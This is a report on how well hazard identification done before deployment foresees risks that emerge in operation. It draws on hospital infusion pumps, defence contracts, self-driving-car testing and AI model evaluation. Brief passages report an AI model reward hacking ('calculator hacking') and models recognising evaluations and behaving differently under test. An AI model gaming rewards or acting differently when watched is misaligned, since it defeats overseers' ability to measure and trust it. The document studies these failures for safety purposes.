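# Whether hazard identification done before deployment detects the risks that appear afterwards

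## Hazard identification, lifecycle phases, and what it means to validate a method

Hazard identification is the part of safety engineering in which people list the ways a system could cause harm, before anyone judges how likely or severe each one is. Chemical companies do it for new plants, hospitals for new equipment, defence ministries for vehicles and weapons, and AI developers for new models. Much of this work happens while the system is still a drawing or a prototype and changing the design is cheap, but much of any harm comes later, once the system is in use. How much of what goes wrong then was on the list or showed up in the tests?

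In October 2003 the University of Wisconsin Hospital and Clinics introduced "smart" infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's vein at a set rate and sound an alarm when someone programs a dose outside preset limits. Before the launch, 22 people from anaesthesiology, nursing, pharmacy, engineering and other departments spent 46 hours in meetings over four and a half months, working out how the pumps and the work around them could fail. According to Carayon and Wetterneck (2006), in *Medication Error Reduction, Technologies, and Human Factors Final Report*, the team listed over 200 failures and the hospital delayed the launch by a month to act on the recommendations, yet five events followed that the team had not anticipated. Wetterneck, Skibinski, Roberts and colleagues (2006), in *Using failure mode and effects analysis to plan implementation*, judged the exercise useful for finding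 problems, probably rightly, but it is hard to know how incomplete such a list is.

### Terms and phases

A hazard is a condition or event that can lead to harm. VTT, the Finnish technical research centre, describes it as a state that comes before a loss and that designers can eliminate or control. For example, a pump that can run unchecked is a hazard, and a patient's death is the loss. Risk is a judgement about a hazard, usually combining how severe the harm would be with how likely it is. An incident is an event in operation that harmed someone or clearly could have.

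Engineers record each hazard, and what the team did about it, in a hazard log, which they maintain and which is meant to grow over time. Under UK government safety procedures, an independent safety auditor and a safety panel endorse the log at set points in a project, including system acceptance and introduction to service.

Those points belong to lifecycle phases, the stages in a system's life. The UK Ministry of Defence divides them into concept, assessment, demonstration, manufacture, in service and disposal. Software and AI models divide more naturally into concept, design, testing, release, operation, modification and retirement. Deployment is the start of real use by the intended users in the intended settings. AI developers often use a new model inside their own organisation before then, which is called internal deployment.

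Showing that a method works well in the phase where it was validated is different from showing that it finds risks that arise in another phase, though people easily confuse the two. If two teams study the same drawings and identify nearly the same hazards, their agreement is good evidence about how thoroughly people can read those drawings. It is much weaker evidence about whether the method would find a hazard that appears in the fourth year of operation, when a maintenance crew has got into the habit of silencing an alarm.

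### How teams make the list

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) goes back to a 1949 US military procedure. The team breaks a machine into components, or a process into steps, and writes down how each one can fail, why, and how the failure would affect first its immediate surroundings and then the whole system. *Traditional Hazard Analysis*, a set of lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, gives the example of a crane's hoist motor whose bearings wear out, so that the motor stops and the load is left hanging. Hospital teams usually add scores. In *Standardised concentrations of morphine infusions for nurse/patient-controlled analgesia use in children*, 17 nurses, doctors and pharmacists scored each possible failure for severity, probability and how easily someone would detect it. FMEA traces the effects of one failure at a time, so it misses combinations of failures, and the team must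 already know how a part can fail.

Imperial Chemical Industries developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) in the early 1960s for chemical plants. *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014) describes the procedure. The team divides the plant into sections, such as a tank or a length of pipe, then pairs guide words with physical quantities to identify deviations. For example, "more" with "flow" gives increased flow, and "less" with "pressure" gives a pressure drop. The team works out the consequences of each deviation. If they include a possible accident, it looks for the causes, checks which safeguards exist and decides whether they are enough. The guide words lead the team to consider deviations that nobody would have raised unprompted. The answers still rest heavily on the engineers' judgement, and MIT OpenCourseWare adds that a HAZOP may leave out hazards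 from stable factors, which are always present and so never count as deviations.

The structured what-if technique (SWIFT) is a looser version of a HAZOP meeting, quicker but coarser. A facilitator asks the team "what if" questions about whole functions or subsystems, such as what happens if the power fails, the operator is new or the delivery comes late. The group uses a checklist of categories to avoid stopping too soon. The UK Ministry of Defence lists SWIFT alongside FMEA and HAZOP, and warns that no one approach is likely to be enough.

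Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from control instead of parts. The main guide to it is by Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*. Thomas (2019) teaches it in four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent, the hazards that lead to them, and the boundary of the system.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to what, and what feedback comes back.
3. Go through each command and find the ways in which it could be unsafe.
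4. Work out the scenarios in which that would happen.

In an earlier presentation, Thomas (2013) sorts unsafe commands into four types: a command needed for safety is not given, an unsafe command is given, a command is given too early or too late, or a command stops too soon or lasts too long. Every controller, whether a person or software, acts on a process model, which represents the state of what it controls. Accidents often happen when that model is wrong.

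A car with a push-button ignition shows how FMEA and STPA differ. An FMEA team examines the car part by part. The button's contact could corrode, so the engine would not start or stop. The pedal's return spring could break, so the throttle would stay open and the car would keep accelerating. A rubber seal in the brakes could leak, so the pedal would sink to the floor. For each of these failures, the team can specify a better part or a spare one.

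An STPA team would begin with a loss, such as an injury, and a hazard, such as a car that accelerates when the driver wants it to slow down. The driver commands the engine's computer through the button, so the team checks the command "switch off" against the four types. The driver may never give it, not knowing that the button works while the car is moving. The driver may give it at speed on a bend, where losing engine power is itself dangerous. The driver may also give it too late, or let go of the button too soon. Suppose the designers had the computer ignore any press shorter than three seconds while the car is moving, so that an accidental press would not cut the engine on a motorway. A driver who has only ever switched off a parked car with a tap will tap the button while moving, and the engine will keep running. FMEA has no row for this because the button works, the software does what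 its specification requires, and no part has failed.

Some failures are harmless, and dangerous behaviour can occur without any failure, a distinction also drawn by INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture illustrates it with 102 incidents of uncontrolled acceleration in Toyota cars between 2004 and 2009, in which, according to the lecturer, the button and the software were both reliable. The distinction holds regardless of how many of those incidents came from sticking pedals or drivers' mistakes. It is a reason to expect STPA teams to list hazards that FMEA teams leave out, but it is not yet evidence that they list more of the hazards that later cause incidents.

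AI developers mostly use other terms for hazard identification. Threat modelling, the closest parallel to a hazard list, means writing down who or what could cause harm with a model, and by what route. In red teaming, people or other models try to make the model behave harmfully, partly to confirm known weaknesses and partly to find new ones. Pre-deployment evaluation tests a model's abilities and behaviour before release. Engineers can work from a pump's parts list or a chemical plant's drawings, but nobody can predict a model's behaviour from its design. Developers have to run the model, so listing hazards overlaps with testing for them. Evaluations mostly measure hazards that somebody has already identified, and a reassuring score on a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons is no evidence about a hazard for which nobody wrote a test.

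### Three measures, and the one that reaches past deployment

Engineers relied on these methods for decades with little check on whether they worked. The Finnish researcher Jouko Suokas complained of this in his doctoral dissertation. Suokas (1985), in *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, tested HAZOP and a method called work safety analysis against three different yardsticks: other analysts studying the same object, other methods, and actual accidents. Suokas (1988), in *Evaluation of the Quality of Safety and Risk Analysis*, then proposed reliability, coverage and validity as general measures of quality. Caseley, Guerra and Froome, in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, give them as fractions:

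Reliability = hazards that one team found ÷ all hazards found in the experiment

Coverage = hazards that the method found ÷ all hazards found in the experiment that the method is designed to look for

Validity = hazards in accident reports that the method also found ÷ all hazards in accident reports

Suppose one team lists 20 hazards, another lists 30, and 15 appear on both lists. Together they have 35 different hazards, of which the first team found 57 percent and the second 86 percent. These percentages are the teams' reliability. Over some years in service, accident reports then show ten kinds of hazard, six of them on the longer list, so the validity of that list is 60 percent. No one could have predicted that figure from the second team's reliability.

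This is because reliability and coverage both divide by the number of hazards found during the experiment. A hazard that every team and method missed is in neither the numerator nor the denominator, so two teams with the same blind spot can each score 100 percent. Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals, partly corrects for this. It estimates the total number of hazards, including those nobody found, by multiplying the lengths of the two lists and dividing by the number of hazards that appear on both. In the example, that gives 20 × 30 ÷ 15 = 40 hazards, five of them still undiscovered. The estimate assumes that the teams searched independently and that all hazards were equally easy to find. If both teams found the obvious hazards and missed the obscure ones, the overlap is too large and the estimated total too small.

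Validity is the only one of the three measures whose denominator comes from operation, so it is the only one that covers the period after deployment. From here on, this report calls it the foreseen share, meaning the fraction of incidents reported in operation whose type was already on the hazard list. The new name is plainer and avoids confusion, since "valid" in ordinary speech could describe all three measures. The choice of measure matters, because Caseley and colleagues give Suokas's figures for HAZOP as 89 percent for coverage but 71 percent for validity.

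The foreseen share can only count hazards that have already produced a report, and Caseley and colleagues point out that a system may be scrapped without some of its hazards ever having appeared. Vague entries also inflate the share. In the project they studied, two contractors were competing for one British defence contract. One listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate technical manuals as separate hazards, while the other wrote "human error". Almost any mishap involving a person would count as foreseen under the second entry, but that entry would have been of very little use to a designer.

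Some validity figures do not come from a hazard list written before the accidents. For *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, Suokas and Pyy (1988) collected 51 incident descriptions from seven Finnish process plants and 18 more from a databank, then judged which of the contributing causes four methods would have identified if applied across the plant. The resulting validity figure was 0.55. The judges already knew what had happened, and causes tend to look easier to find in hindsight, so figures of this kind probably overstate how well the methods work. Comparing a dated list written before deployment with later reports gives better evidence, but there is less of it. Checks of any kind are scarce. The thesis *Validation in Risk and Hazard Analysis in Safety-Critical Industries* concludes that researchers do not commonly validate their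 analyses and that practitioners have no clear guidance on how to do it.

### Listing, rating and acting

When people say that an analysis "detected" a risk, they may mean that it listed the hazard, that the team rated the hazard correctly, or that someone acted on it effectively. The foreseen share measures only whether hazards were listed.

Teams that identify the same hazard can rate its severity differently. By the end of the phase that Caseley and colleagues studied, the two contractors had 35 hazards in common and gave the same severity to 23 of them. For two others, one contractor wrote "negligible" where the other wrote "catastrophic". Most of the wide gaps had a reasonable explanation (one design used more toxic materials than the other), but a team is unlikely to give much money or attention to a hazard it has marked as negligible.

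Acting can also fail, as it did with the Wisconsin pumps. Three weeks after they came into use, a 58-year-old man was in the operating room for heart surgery when his blood pressure suddenly fell. A whole bottle of nitroglycerin, which lowers blood pressure, had emptied through a pump that was supposed to be paused. He recovered. *Tubing Misload Allows Free Flow Event with Smart Intravenous Infusion Pump* (Schroeder et al., 2006) traced the fault to a plastic fitting on the tubing, which someone had pushed in from the front instead of lowering in from above. The door still latched, but the mechanism could no longer squeeze the tube shut. Because the pump hung at eye level, nobody could see the gap at the top of the door, and the alarm message during setup had indicated a blockage when the real danger was unrestricted flow.

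Before launch, the hospital's team had read reports of two kinds of misload with this tubing, one of them poorly understood and hard to reproduce, so the training concentrated on loading the fitting correctly. Schroeder and colleagues concluded that such training cannot be relied on to overcome a design flaw, and the manufacturer later modified the pump.

It is hard to say whether the team had foreseen the event. Schroeder and colleagues write that the analysis did not predict this failure. Carayon and Wetterneck write in one place that the team had identified the nature of the free flow but could not make it happen, and in another that it was one of the five events nobody anticipated. Both descriptions are defensible, because the answer depends on how specific an entry on the list must be. The team foresaw the event if "tubing loaded wrongly" is specific enough, but not if the entry has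 to read "drug runs freely because the fitting went in from the front".

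## Theory: five ways a later risk goes undetected

If the Wisconsin team missed the free-flow hazard, a more thorough search might have helped. If it found the hazard and trusted the wrong remedy, more searching would have done nothing. In general, a harmful event after deployment can come as a surprise for five reasons:

1. The hazard was already there and the analysts missed it.
2. A later change in the system, its users or its surroundings created the hazard.
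3. The hazard was there, but it led to failures too rarely for the tests to show one.
4. The system behaves differently under test from how it behaves in use.
5. Somebody identified the hazard, and the team then misjudged it or dropped it.

Better methods before deployment could find much of what analysts miss, correct some of what they misjudge, and remove a good part of the difference between test and use. They can do little about very rare failures, and a one-time analysis, however good, cannot determine what risks later changes will bring.

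### Hazards that analysts miss

Every method directs a team's attention to some things and away from others, which is how an FMEA team can overlook the driver's tap on the ignition button. Teams also miss combinations of failures because there are too many to review. A machine with 1,000 parts that can each fail in only one way has 1,000 possible single failures, but 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three, so the team picks the ones that its experience suggests.

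Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that the usual tests before an AI model's release may also cover too narrow a range of what people will do with it. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 with a habit it later named "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns credit through a trick instead of doing the task properly. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, later audited the model's replies to real past conversations and concluded that the same audit, done before release, would have revealed the habit.

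A better method can solve the problem in this case, because the hazard already exists and the analysts can examine the system. A second team, or a method that misses different hazards, may well find it, but it is hard to know when to stop looking.

### Hazards that later change creates

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes how, after an AI system is released, the data it receives may shift, people may adapt to its outputs, and new uses may appear. The paper's example of an unintended use is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew within a day, after users got it to post racist abuse.

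Changes of this kind can also come from inside an organisation, without anyone deciding on them. In the classic account, *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) pictures all the ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. The company goes out of business beyond the first, the workload becomes intolerable beyond the second, and the work becomes unsafe beyond the third. Managers move the work away from economic failure by demanding efficiency, and workers move it away from excessive effort by finding easier ways to do things. Both pressures move the work towards the safety boundary, and only campaigns for "safety culture" counter them.

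The movement happens in small steps. People constantly try slight variations on how they work and keep the ones that save time or money. Rasmussen compares these variations to Brownian motion, the random jiggling of particles in a fluid. A hazardous plant usually has several layers of protection, so a worker who weakens one sees no bad result and has no reason to stop. Somebody in another department may be weakening another layer at the same time, for equally sensible reasons.

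Rasmussen illustrates this with the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open. A shipyard had added equipment that made the ferry heavier. Truck companies routinely overloaded their vehicles, and the ferry carried too many passengers. Managers moved it to a port whose berth required a different docking procedure, and pressed the crew to hurry. Each was trying to save money or time in their own work, and none could easily see how the decisions combined. One person's act was then enough to cause the disaster.

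He makes the same argument about Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl, where he says court reports show a systematic migration towards the accident rather than a coincidence of independent errors. This evidence is somewhat one-sided, because all four cases are disasters that investigators examined afterwards, and he doesn't compare them with organisations that cut the same corners for decades without an accident. The account is more convincing about how practice drifts than about how often drift ends in catastrophe.

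Rasmussen's account explains why a hazard analysis becomes outdated. He observes that workers practically never follow instructions to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike by "working according to rules". An analyst who assumes that workers follow the written procedure is therefore slightly wrong from the start, and the error probably grows each year.

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, argues in *Managing Operational Risk through an Assumption-Based Leading Safety Indicators Program* that the conclusions of any hazard analysis rest on assumptions, and that accidents become possible when these stop being true. The team misses a hazard when an assumption was false from the start, and a new hazard arises when an assumption that was true stops holding.

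In an example from Flight Safety Foundation slides (2018), each of the two pilots has a flight director, a display that shows how to steer, and the analysts assume that the crew will switch both off together. If one stays on, the pilot flying may wrongly believe that the automatic throttle is holding the plane's speed, pull the nose up to climb, and lose airspeed until the aircraft is out of control. The analysis is sound as long as crews do switch off both. If a new training course or a busier approach changes their habits, the hazard appears even though the aircraft has not changed.

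An imaginative team can anticipate some of these changes, and Leveson's textbook *Engineering a Safer World* includes a step for considering how controls degrade over time. But a team that predicts crews might stop doing something still can't know before deployment whether they will have stopped by the fourth year of operation, because the evidence doesn't exist yet. The team also can't design protection against every possible change, because the list is endless. A one-off analysis therefore can't solve the problem, and somebody has to keep checking the assumptions during operation.

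### Failures too rare to appear in the tests

Some hazards are present from the start and stay hidden because they seldom lead to a failure. The mathematics is simple. Suppose that a system fails on any one trial with probability p, and that the trials are independent, so that one result has no effect on the next. The chance that one trial goes well is 1 − p, and the chance that n trials in a row all go well is (1 − p)^n. In every other case the testers see at least one failure, so:

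Chance of at least one failure in n trials = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a chatbot failure occurs once in 10 million conversations and the developer tests 1 million before release, the probability that the failure never appears in testing, (1 − p)^n, is about 0.905. It therefore has about a 9.5 percent chance of appearing. Testing 10 million conversations would raise that chance to 63 percent, and reaching 95 percent would take 30 million. If the chatbot then handles 100 million conversations a day, the failure will happen about ten times a day.

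Now suppose the tests are over and there were no failures. How high could p still be? The usual convention is to find the value at which a clean result would have had only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p is about 3/n. This 95 percent upper bound for n trials with no events is called the rule of three. After a million clean conversations, the bound is three in a million, which is 30 times the true rate in the example. If p were higher than the bound, a clean run of that length would happen less than 5 percent of the time. This is not the same as a 95 percent probability that p lies below the bound.

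The formula also helps distinguish rare failures from overlooked ones. According to Williams and colleagues, a later model, GPT-5.4, engaged in calculator hacking in about 35 of every 100,000 production conversations. At that rate, a random sample of 10,000 conversations has a 97 percent chance of containing at least one case. Rarity would be a poor explanation for missing it, although someone still has to recognise the case as misbehaviour. For misbehaviour that was both new and misaligned, they set a threshold of about 0.003 percent, which is also the bound that the rule of three gives when 100,000 conversations contain no cases. Misbehaviour that occurred once in a million conversations would fall far below that threshold.

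All this assumes that the trials resemble real use. Testers can improve their chances of finding a failure by targeting situations where it is likely, as red teams do, but they then need some idea of what to target, and their results no longer show how often the failure will occur in ordinary use. Counting failures in realistic conditions can include those with causes nobody identified beforehand, such as a road death involving a self-driving car.

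Software that can kill people often has to fail so rarely that realistic testing cannot confirm it meets the requirement. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, considers a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so engineers testing one copy would wait about 1.1 million years to see a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli add that budgets rarely allow for more than ten.

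One of the two shortcuts they also examined is to fix each bug as it turns up and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output, so that the system fails only when at least two versions are wrong at once. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, the combined system fails about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make similar mistakes. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which John Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found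 far more joint failures than independence would predict. Measuring the rate of joint failures directly takes as much testing as measuring the failure rate of the whole system.

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and that engineers can test quickly. If a system acts once a month in service and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. The exception doesn't cover a flight-control computer, which handles ten or more inputs a second. Chatbots are closer to the exception, since a developer can run many conversations in parallel, but their warning about checking the answers applies to chatbots too. Somebody has to decide whether each output was right, and this often takes longer than producing it.

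Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached much the same conclusion in 1993 using a Bayesian approach, in which an assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence. If the assessor knows nothing beforehand and treats every value of p as equally likely, then after n trials without a failure, the probability that the next n will also be free of failures is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half. A thousand hours of perfect operation thus give roughly even odds of another thousand, far less assurance than an airliner needs. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that engineers could add other evidence, such as good practice and experience with similar products, but they thought this would not raise the reliability one could demonstrate by enough.

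Later work has mostly accepted their arithmetic and looked for better ways to use the other evidence. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case. Strigini helped develop conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence justifies and the method uses the worst case for everything else.

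*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it is at least as safe. But engineers may already be 90 percent confident that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver, perhaps because a simple, separately verified subsystem can always stop it. For the remaining 10 percent, the method assumes that the car is only just less safe than a human driver, because that is the hardest case to rule out by driving.

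If the engineers start out 90 percent confident, the odds in the car's favour are 9 to 1. Reaching 95 percent confidence means raising them to 19 to 1, roughly double, which takes 69 million clean miles. If the engineers start out only 10 percent confident, the odds are 1 to 9 and have to rise 171-fold, which takes 476 million miles. Most of the confidence in the first case therefore comes from the prior evidence. This answers the claim that testing alone is hopeless, but the dispute then becomes whether anyone can justify the initial 90 percent. And since the engineers' prior belief concerns a car 100 times safer than a human, no amount of driving will support a claim that it is safer than that.

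The method can also mislead assessors who have poor data. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, considered a monitor that should intervene when a car is about to do something unsafe. If the records show that the monitor failed but not whether it braked needlessly or missed a danger, the assessor can become dangerously overconfident even when trying to be cautious. They also describe proposals for staged deployment, in which a company starts with few vehicles and adds more as safe miles accumulate. This limits the early risk, but the company collects part of the evidence after deployment.

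Changing where the car drives or what software it runs can greatly increase the testing it needs. Zhao and colleagues consider a company that wants to move the car to another city after its 69 million clean miles in the first. If the engineers are certain that the new city is no more dangerous for the car, they need no further testing. If they are 99 percent sure, they need about 19 million more miles. If they are 80 percent sure, they need about 170 million, which is more than the car needed in the original city. The same figures apply to a new version of the software in the same city.

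### Systems that behave differently under test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test and reduced exhaust fumes during it. On the road, the cars polluted far more. Vadlamani and colleagues mention the scandal alongside a dispute from the 1990s, in which the company Pendragon accused Sun Microsystems of tailoring its software to Pendragon's speed benchmark.

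A risk can go undetected when a test differs from real use and the system, or the people running it, respond to the difference, even if nobody intends to deceive. Plant operators are likely to follow the procedure more closely while an assessor is watching, and AI models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Running more trials does not solve this problem. If a car never exceeds the limit in the laboratory, a million clean laboratory runs do not show whether it will exceed the limit on the motorway, and the very small bound produced by the rule of three does not apply there.

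A better method can help, either by removing the cues that reveal the test or by measuring the system in ordinary use. How much it helps depends on whether the testers know which cues matter, because they may remove the obvious ones and miss another.

### Hazards that teams misjudge or drop

Sometimes a risk goes undetected even though someone had thought of the hazard before deployment. Leong, Kelly and Alexander (2017) describe how people in safety meetings raise concerns that are plausible but uncertain, and how the group may then discard them instead of recording and tracking them. For example, an engineer who suspects that a sensor misreads in fog, but has no data, is asking colleagues to spend money investigating a guess. If the group doesn't record the suspicion, nobody will collect the data needed to test it.

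An identified hazard can still be given the wrong rating, sometimes with a calculation to support it. Butler and Finelli imagine three versions of a program that each fail once in 100,000 hours. An engineer who assumes the versions fail independently would estimate about three joint failures in 10 billion hours. If the true rate were one in 10 million hours, that estimate would be more than 300 times too low, but the engineer could test the system for 100 years, most likely see no joint failure, and take this as confirmation of the estimate.

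*A systems approach to risk management through leading safety indicators*, a published version of Leveson's work on assumptions, recommends controlling people's biases by judging whether a scenario is plausible instead of how likely it is. This seems sensible for hazards with no track record, where a probability is mostly a guess, but a team that keeps every plausible scenario will need another way to decide what to fix first. Better records and ratings would solve part of the problem, but they will not make a manager delay a launch, and Vadlamani and colleagues argue that competition gives AI companies strong incentives to release quickly.

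### How many surprises were foreseeable?

A less forgiving view is that many surprises were foreseeable but nobody looked for them, and that "the world changed" is often an excuse. Tay's abusive users arrived after release, but anyone who had spent time on Twitter in 2016 could have predicted that some people would try to corrupt a chatbot that learned from them. Calculator hacking was already in the model. Even Rasmussen, whose theory is about change, notes in his diagram of the Zeebrugge accident that analysts can "easily" identify how possible accidents fit together. In his account, the problem was that the people making daily decisions in separate departments could not see the whole picture.

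This argument has considerable merit, particularly for AI, where developers have often released systems after fairly narrow tests. But its examples are weaker than they look, because an investigator traces one accident back along a single path, whereas an analyst working beforehand faces thousands of possible paths, most of which will never lead to an accident. Even if someone could have foreseen each accident, there may be no team that could have foreseen them all. The audit that would have caught calculator hacking was also done in hindsight, after the company knew about the problem.

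The disagreement also depends on how specific a prediction has to be, as it did with the hospital's pump. It was certainly foreseeable that users would try to misuse Tay, but a designer would need to know roughly how. The best evidence would be a document written before the event, but Leong and colleagues describe a habit of discarding uncertain concerns in meetings. The surviving records therefore make surprises look less foreseeable than they were, although hindsight has the opposite effect.

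## Experiments that compare methods before deployment

Hindsight is less of a problem in an experiment, because the analysts do not yet know what will go wrong. The researchers do not know either, so they cannot check the analysts' list of hazards against what actually happened. Most instead have two teams analyse the same system, or apply two methods to it, and compare the lists. This is fairly quick and does not require any accidents to have happened, and it is usually what people mean when they call a hazard identification method validated.

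### Two contractors and one requirement

Caseley and colleagues studied a natural experiment in which two companies competing for a British defence contract each designed equipment for a land vehicle. The companies worked from the same statement of user needs and under the same safety standard, and both used HAZOP together with checklists and their experience of similar projects. Their safety engineers had comparable backgrounds. One company spent 344 hours on three early safety tasks, including the first hazard list, and the other spent 350. As competitors, they also had good reason not to share their work with each other.

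Independent safety auditors compared the two hazard logs halfway through the assessment phase and again at the end. A different auditor did the second comparison without seeing the results of the first.

Each auditor first decided which entries meant the same thing. Some matches were easy, but even simple pairs could be ambiguous. One company wrote "Exposure to excessive noise" and the other "High audible noise level". The auditor treated these as a match, though the second could also cover the danger of an enemy locating the vehicle by its sound. Other entries had no match, because experienced engineers had missed ordinary hazards. One company listed excessive vibration but not inadequate ventilation, and the other listed inadequate ventilation but not excessive vibration.

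The number of matches allows a capture-recapture estimate of the total, N, from the lengths of the two lists, N1 and N2, and the number of hazards on both, N12:

N = N1 × N2 ÷ N12

At the halfway point the companies had listed 46 and 40 hazards, with 22 in common. The first company had found 22 of the second company's 40, or 55 percent. If its 46 hazards were also 55 percent of all hazards, the total would be about 84. The same reasoning gives the second company a detection rate of 22 out of 46, or 48 percent.

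| | Company 1 | Company 2 | In common | Different hazards found | Estimated total | Detection rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway, all entries | 46 | 40 | 22 | 64 | 84 | 55% and 48% |
| Halfway, without features later abandoned | 45 | 33 | 22 | 56 | 67.5 | 67% and 49% |
| End of phase | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 | 47 | 85% and 87.5% |

The halfway lists included hazards from optional features that the customer later abandoned, so the second row is fairer to compare with the end of the phase. In either comparison, the companies appear to have improved a great deal. By the end, only about one hazard remained that neither company had found, according to the estimate.

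Caseley and colleagues suggest that the process had matured, and some of the improvement is probably real, since the second company's list grew by eight hazards. But the number of hazards in common grew by 13, and the number of distinct hazards across both logs fell from 56 to 46. Design decisions may have eliminated some hazards. The companies may also have merged several narrow entries into one broad one, which makes a match more likely even if neither company identified a new hazard. The second auditor may also have been more willing than the first to treat two entries as the same. Caseley and colleagues acknowledge that the matching was subjective, and because the auditor changed, the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the logs themselves.

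The exercise was useful. At the end of the phase, the ministry told the winning company about some of the hazards it had apparently overlooked, and an experienced auditor needed little time to make the comparison.

Caseley and colleagues suggest that the estimate could be used to predict validity, or the foreseen share. They conclude that it may be reasonable to expect to find 85 or 86 percent of hazards early in a project. They report no comparison with incidents involving the equipment in service, so the prediction is untested in this case.

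Suokas's figures for HAZOP give some reason for doubt, since validity was 71 percent, well below coverage at 89 percent. Agreement between analysts on hazards reached 100 percent in only one of three experiments, and agreement fell as low as 50 percent when he also counted the deviations that lead to accidents and the constant pitfalls in a workplace. In one of the cases that Caseley and colleagues summarise, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards. In another, the analysts missed over 40 percent of the hazards in one subsystem.

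### When the overlap misleads

The estimated total is too low when the same hazards are easy for both teams to find.

Suppose a system has 100 hazards, of which 40 are easy and 60 are obscure. Two teams work separately, and each has a 90 percent chance of finding any easy hazard and a 10 percent chance of finding any obscure one. On average:

- Each team lists 36 easy hazards and 6 obscure ones, or 42 in all.
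- Both teams find 40 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 32.4 easy hazards and 60 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.6 obscure ones, so 33 are in common.
- The estimated total is 42 × 42 ÷ 33, or about 53.
- The estimated detection rate is 33 ÷ 42, or 79 percent.

The true total is 100 and the true detection rate is 42 percent. The teams have found 51 different hazards between them, so the estimate implies that only two or three remain, when the actual number is 49. This error can occur without any copying or communication between the teams, because both found the same hazards easy to detect.

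These invented figures resemble the defence study's results at the end of the phase. The resemblance doesn't prove that the contractors missed half the hazards, but a high overlap could occur whether they had found nearly all the hazards or only nearly all the obvious ones. Caseley and colleagues say that the shared requirement, shared standard and similar staff increase confidence in the comparison. These similarities do make the comparison between the two companies fairer, but they make it harder to estimate the total number of hazards, because people with the same training and checklist tend to overlook the same things.

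Suppose that 50 more hazards will arise after deployment, from changes that no one can yet predict. Neither team can list them, so the estimate stays at about 53 and the detection rate at 79 percent. The formula can estimate only the number of hazards that the teams had a chance of finding, including those that both missed.

The formula can also overestimate the total. Suppose a system has 50 hazards from failed parts and 50 from unsafe interactions. One team uses a method that finds 80 percent of the first kind and 20 percent of the second, and the other team's method does the reverse. Each team lists 50 hazards, but only 16 appear on both lists, so the formula gives a total of 156 instead of 100. Low overlap between two different methods may therefore mean that they complement each other well, rather than that many hazards remain unfound.

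### Two workshops at an anticoagulation service

In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) found low overlap when they studied a London service that monitors patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The service operates through hospital departments and over 30 community sites. Too much warfarin can cause bleeding and too little can allow a clot, so patients have a blood test every six to eight weeks and the pharmacist adjusts the dose.

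The researchers ran two workshops on the same day, each with three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. None of the participants had used such methods before, and nobody attended both workshops. The first group spent two hours on SWIFT, asking what would happen if, for example, the clinic didn't get its patient list. The second group spent six hours, including lunch, on a version of FMEA adapted for healthcare. The same facilitators led both workshops, and both groups worked from the same diagram of the clinic's tasks.

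The SWIFT group listed 61 risks and the FMEA group 72. Two of the researchers then compared the lists separately. They agreed only moderately on what counted as a match, so they added a category for partial matches and settled the remaining disagreements by discussion. Of the 61 SWIFT risks, 17 had a full match on the other list, 11 had a partial match and 33 had none. Of the 72 FMEA risks, 16 had a full match, 14 a partial match and 42 none. (The numbers differ because one broad entry could match two narrow ones.)

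The serious risks did not overlap any better. The FMEA group gave its highest rating to 12 risks that it wanted to analyse further. None of the 12 had a full match on the SWIFT list, and seven had no match at all, including a failure to make sure the patient understands a new dose. The SWIFT group chose three risks as especially important. Two were on the FMEA list, but without a high rating.

Potts and colleagues estimated the total number of risks at 190, counting each partial match as half. They used the Chapman method, which adds one to each number to reduce a bias in small samples:

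N = (N1 + 1) × (N2 + 1) ÷ (N12 + 1) − 1

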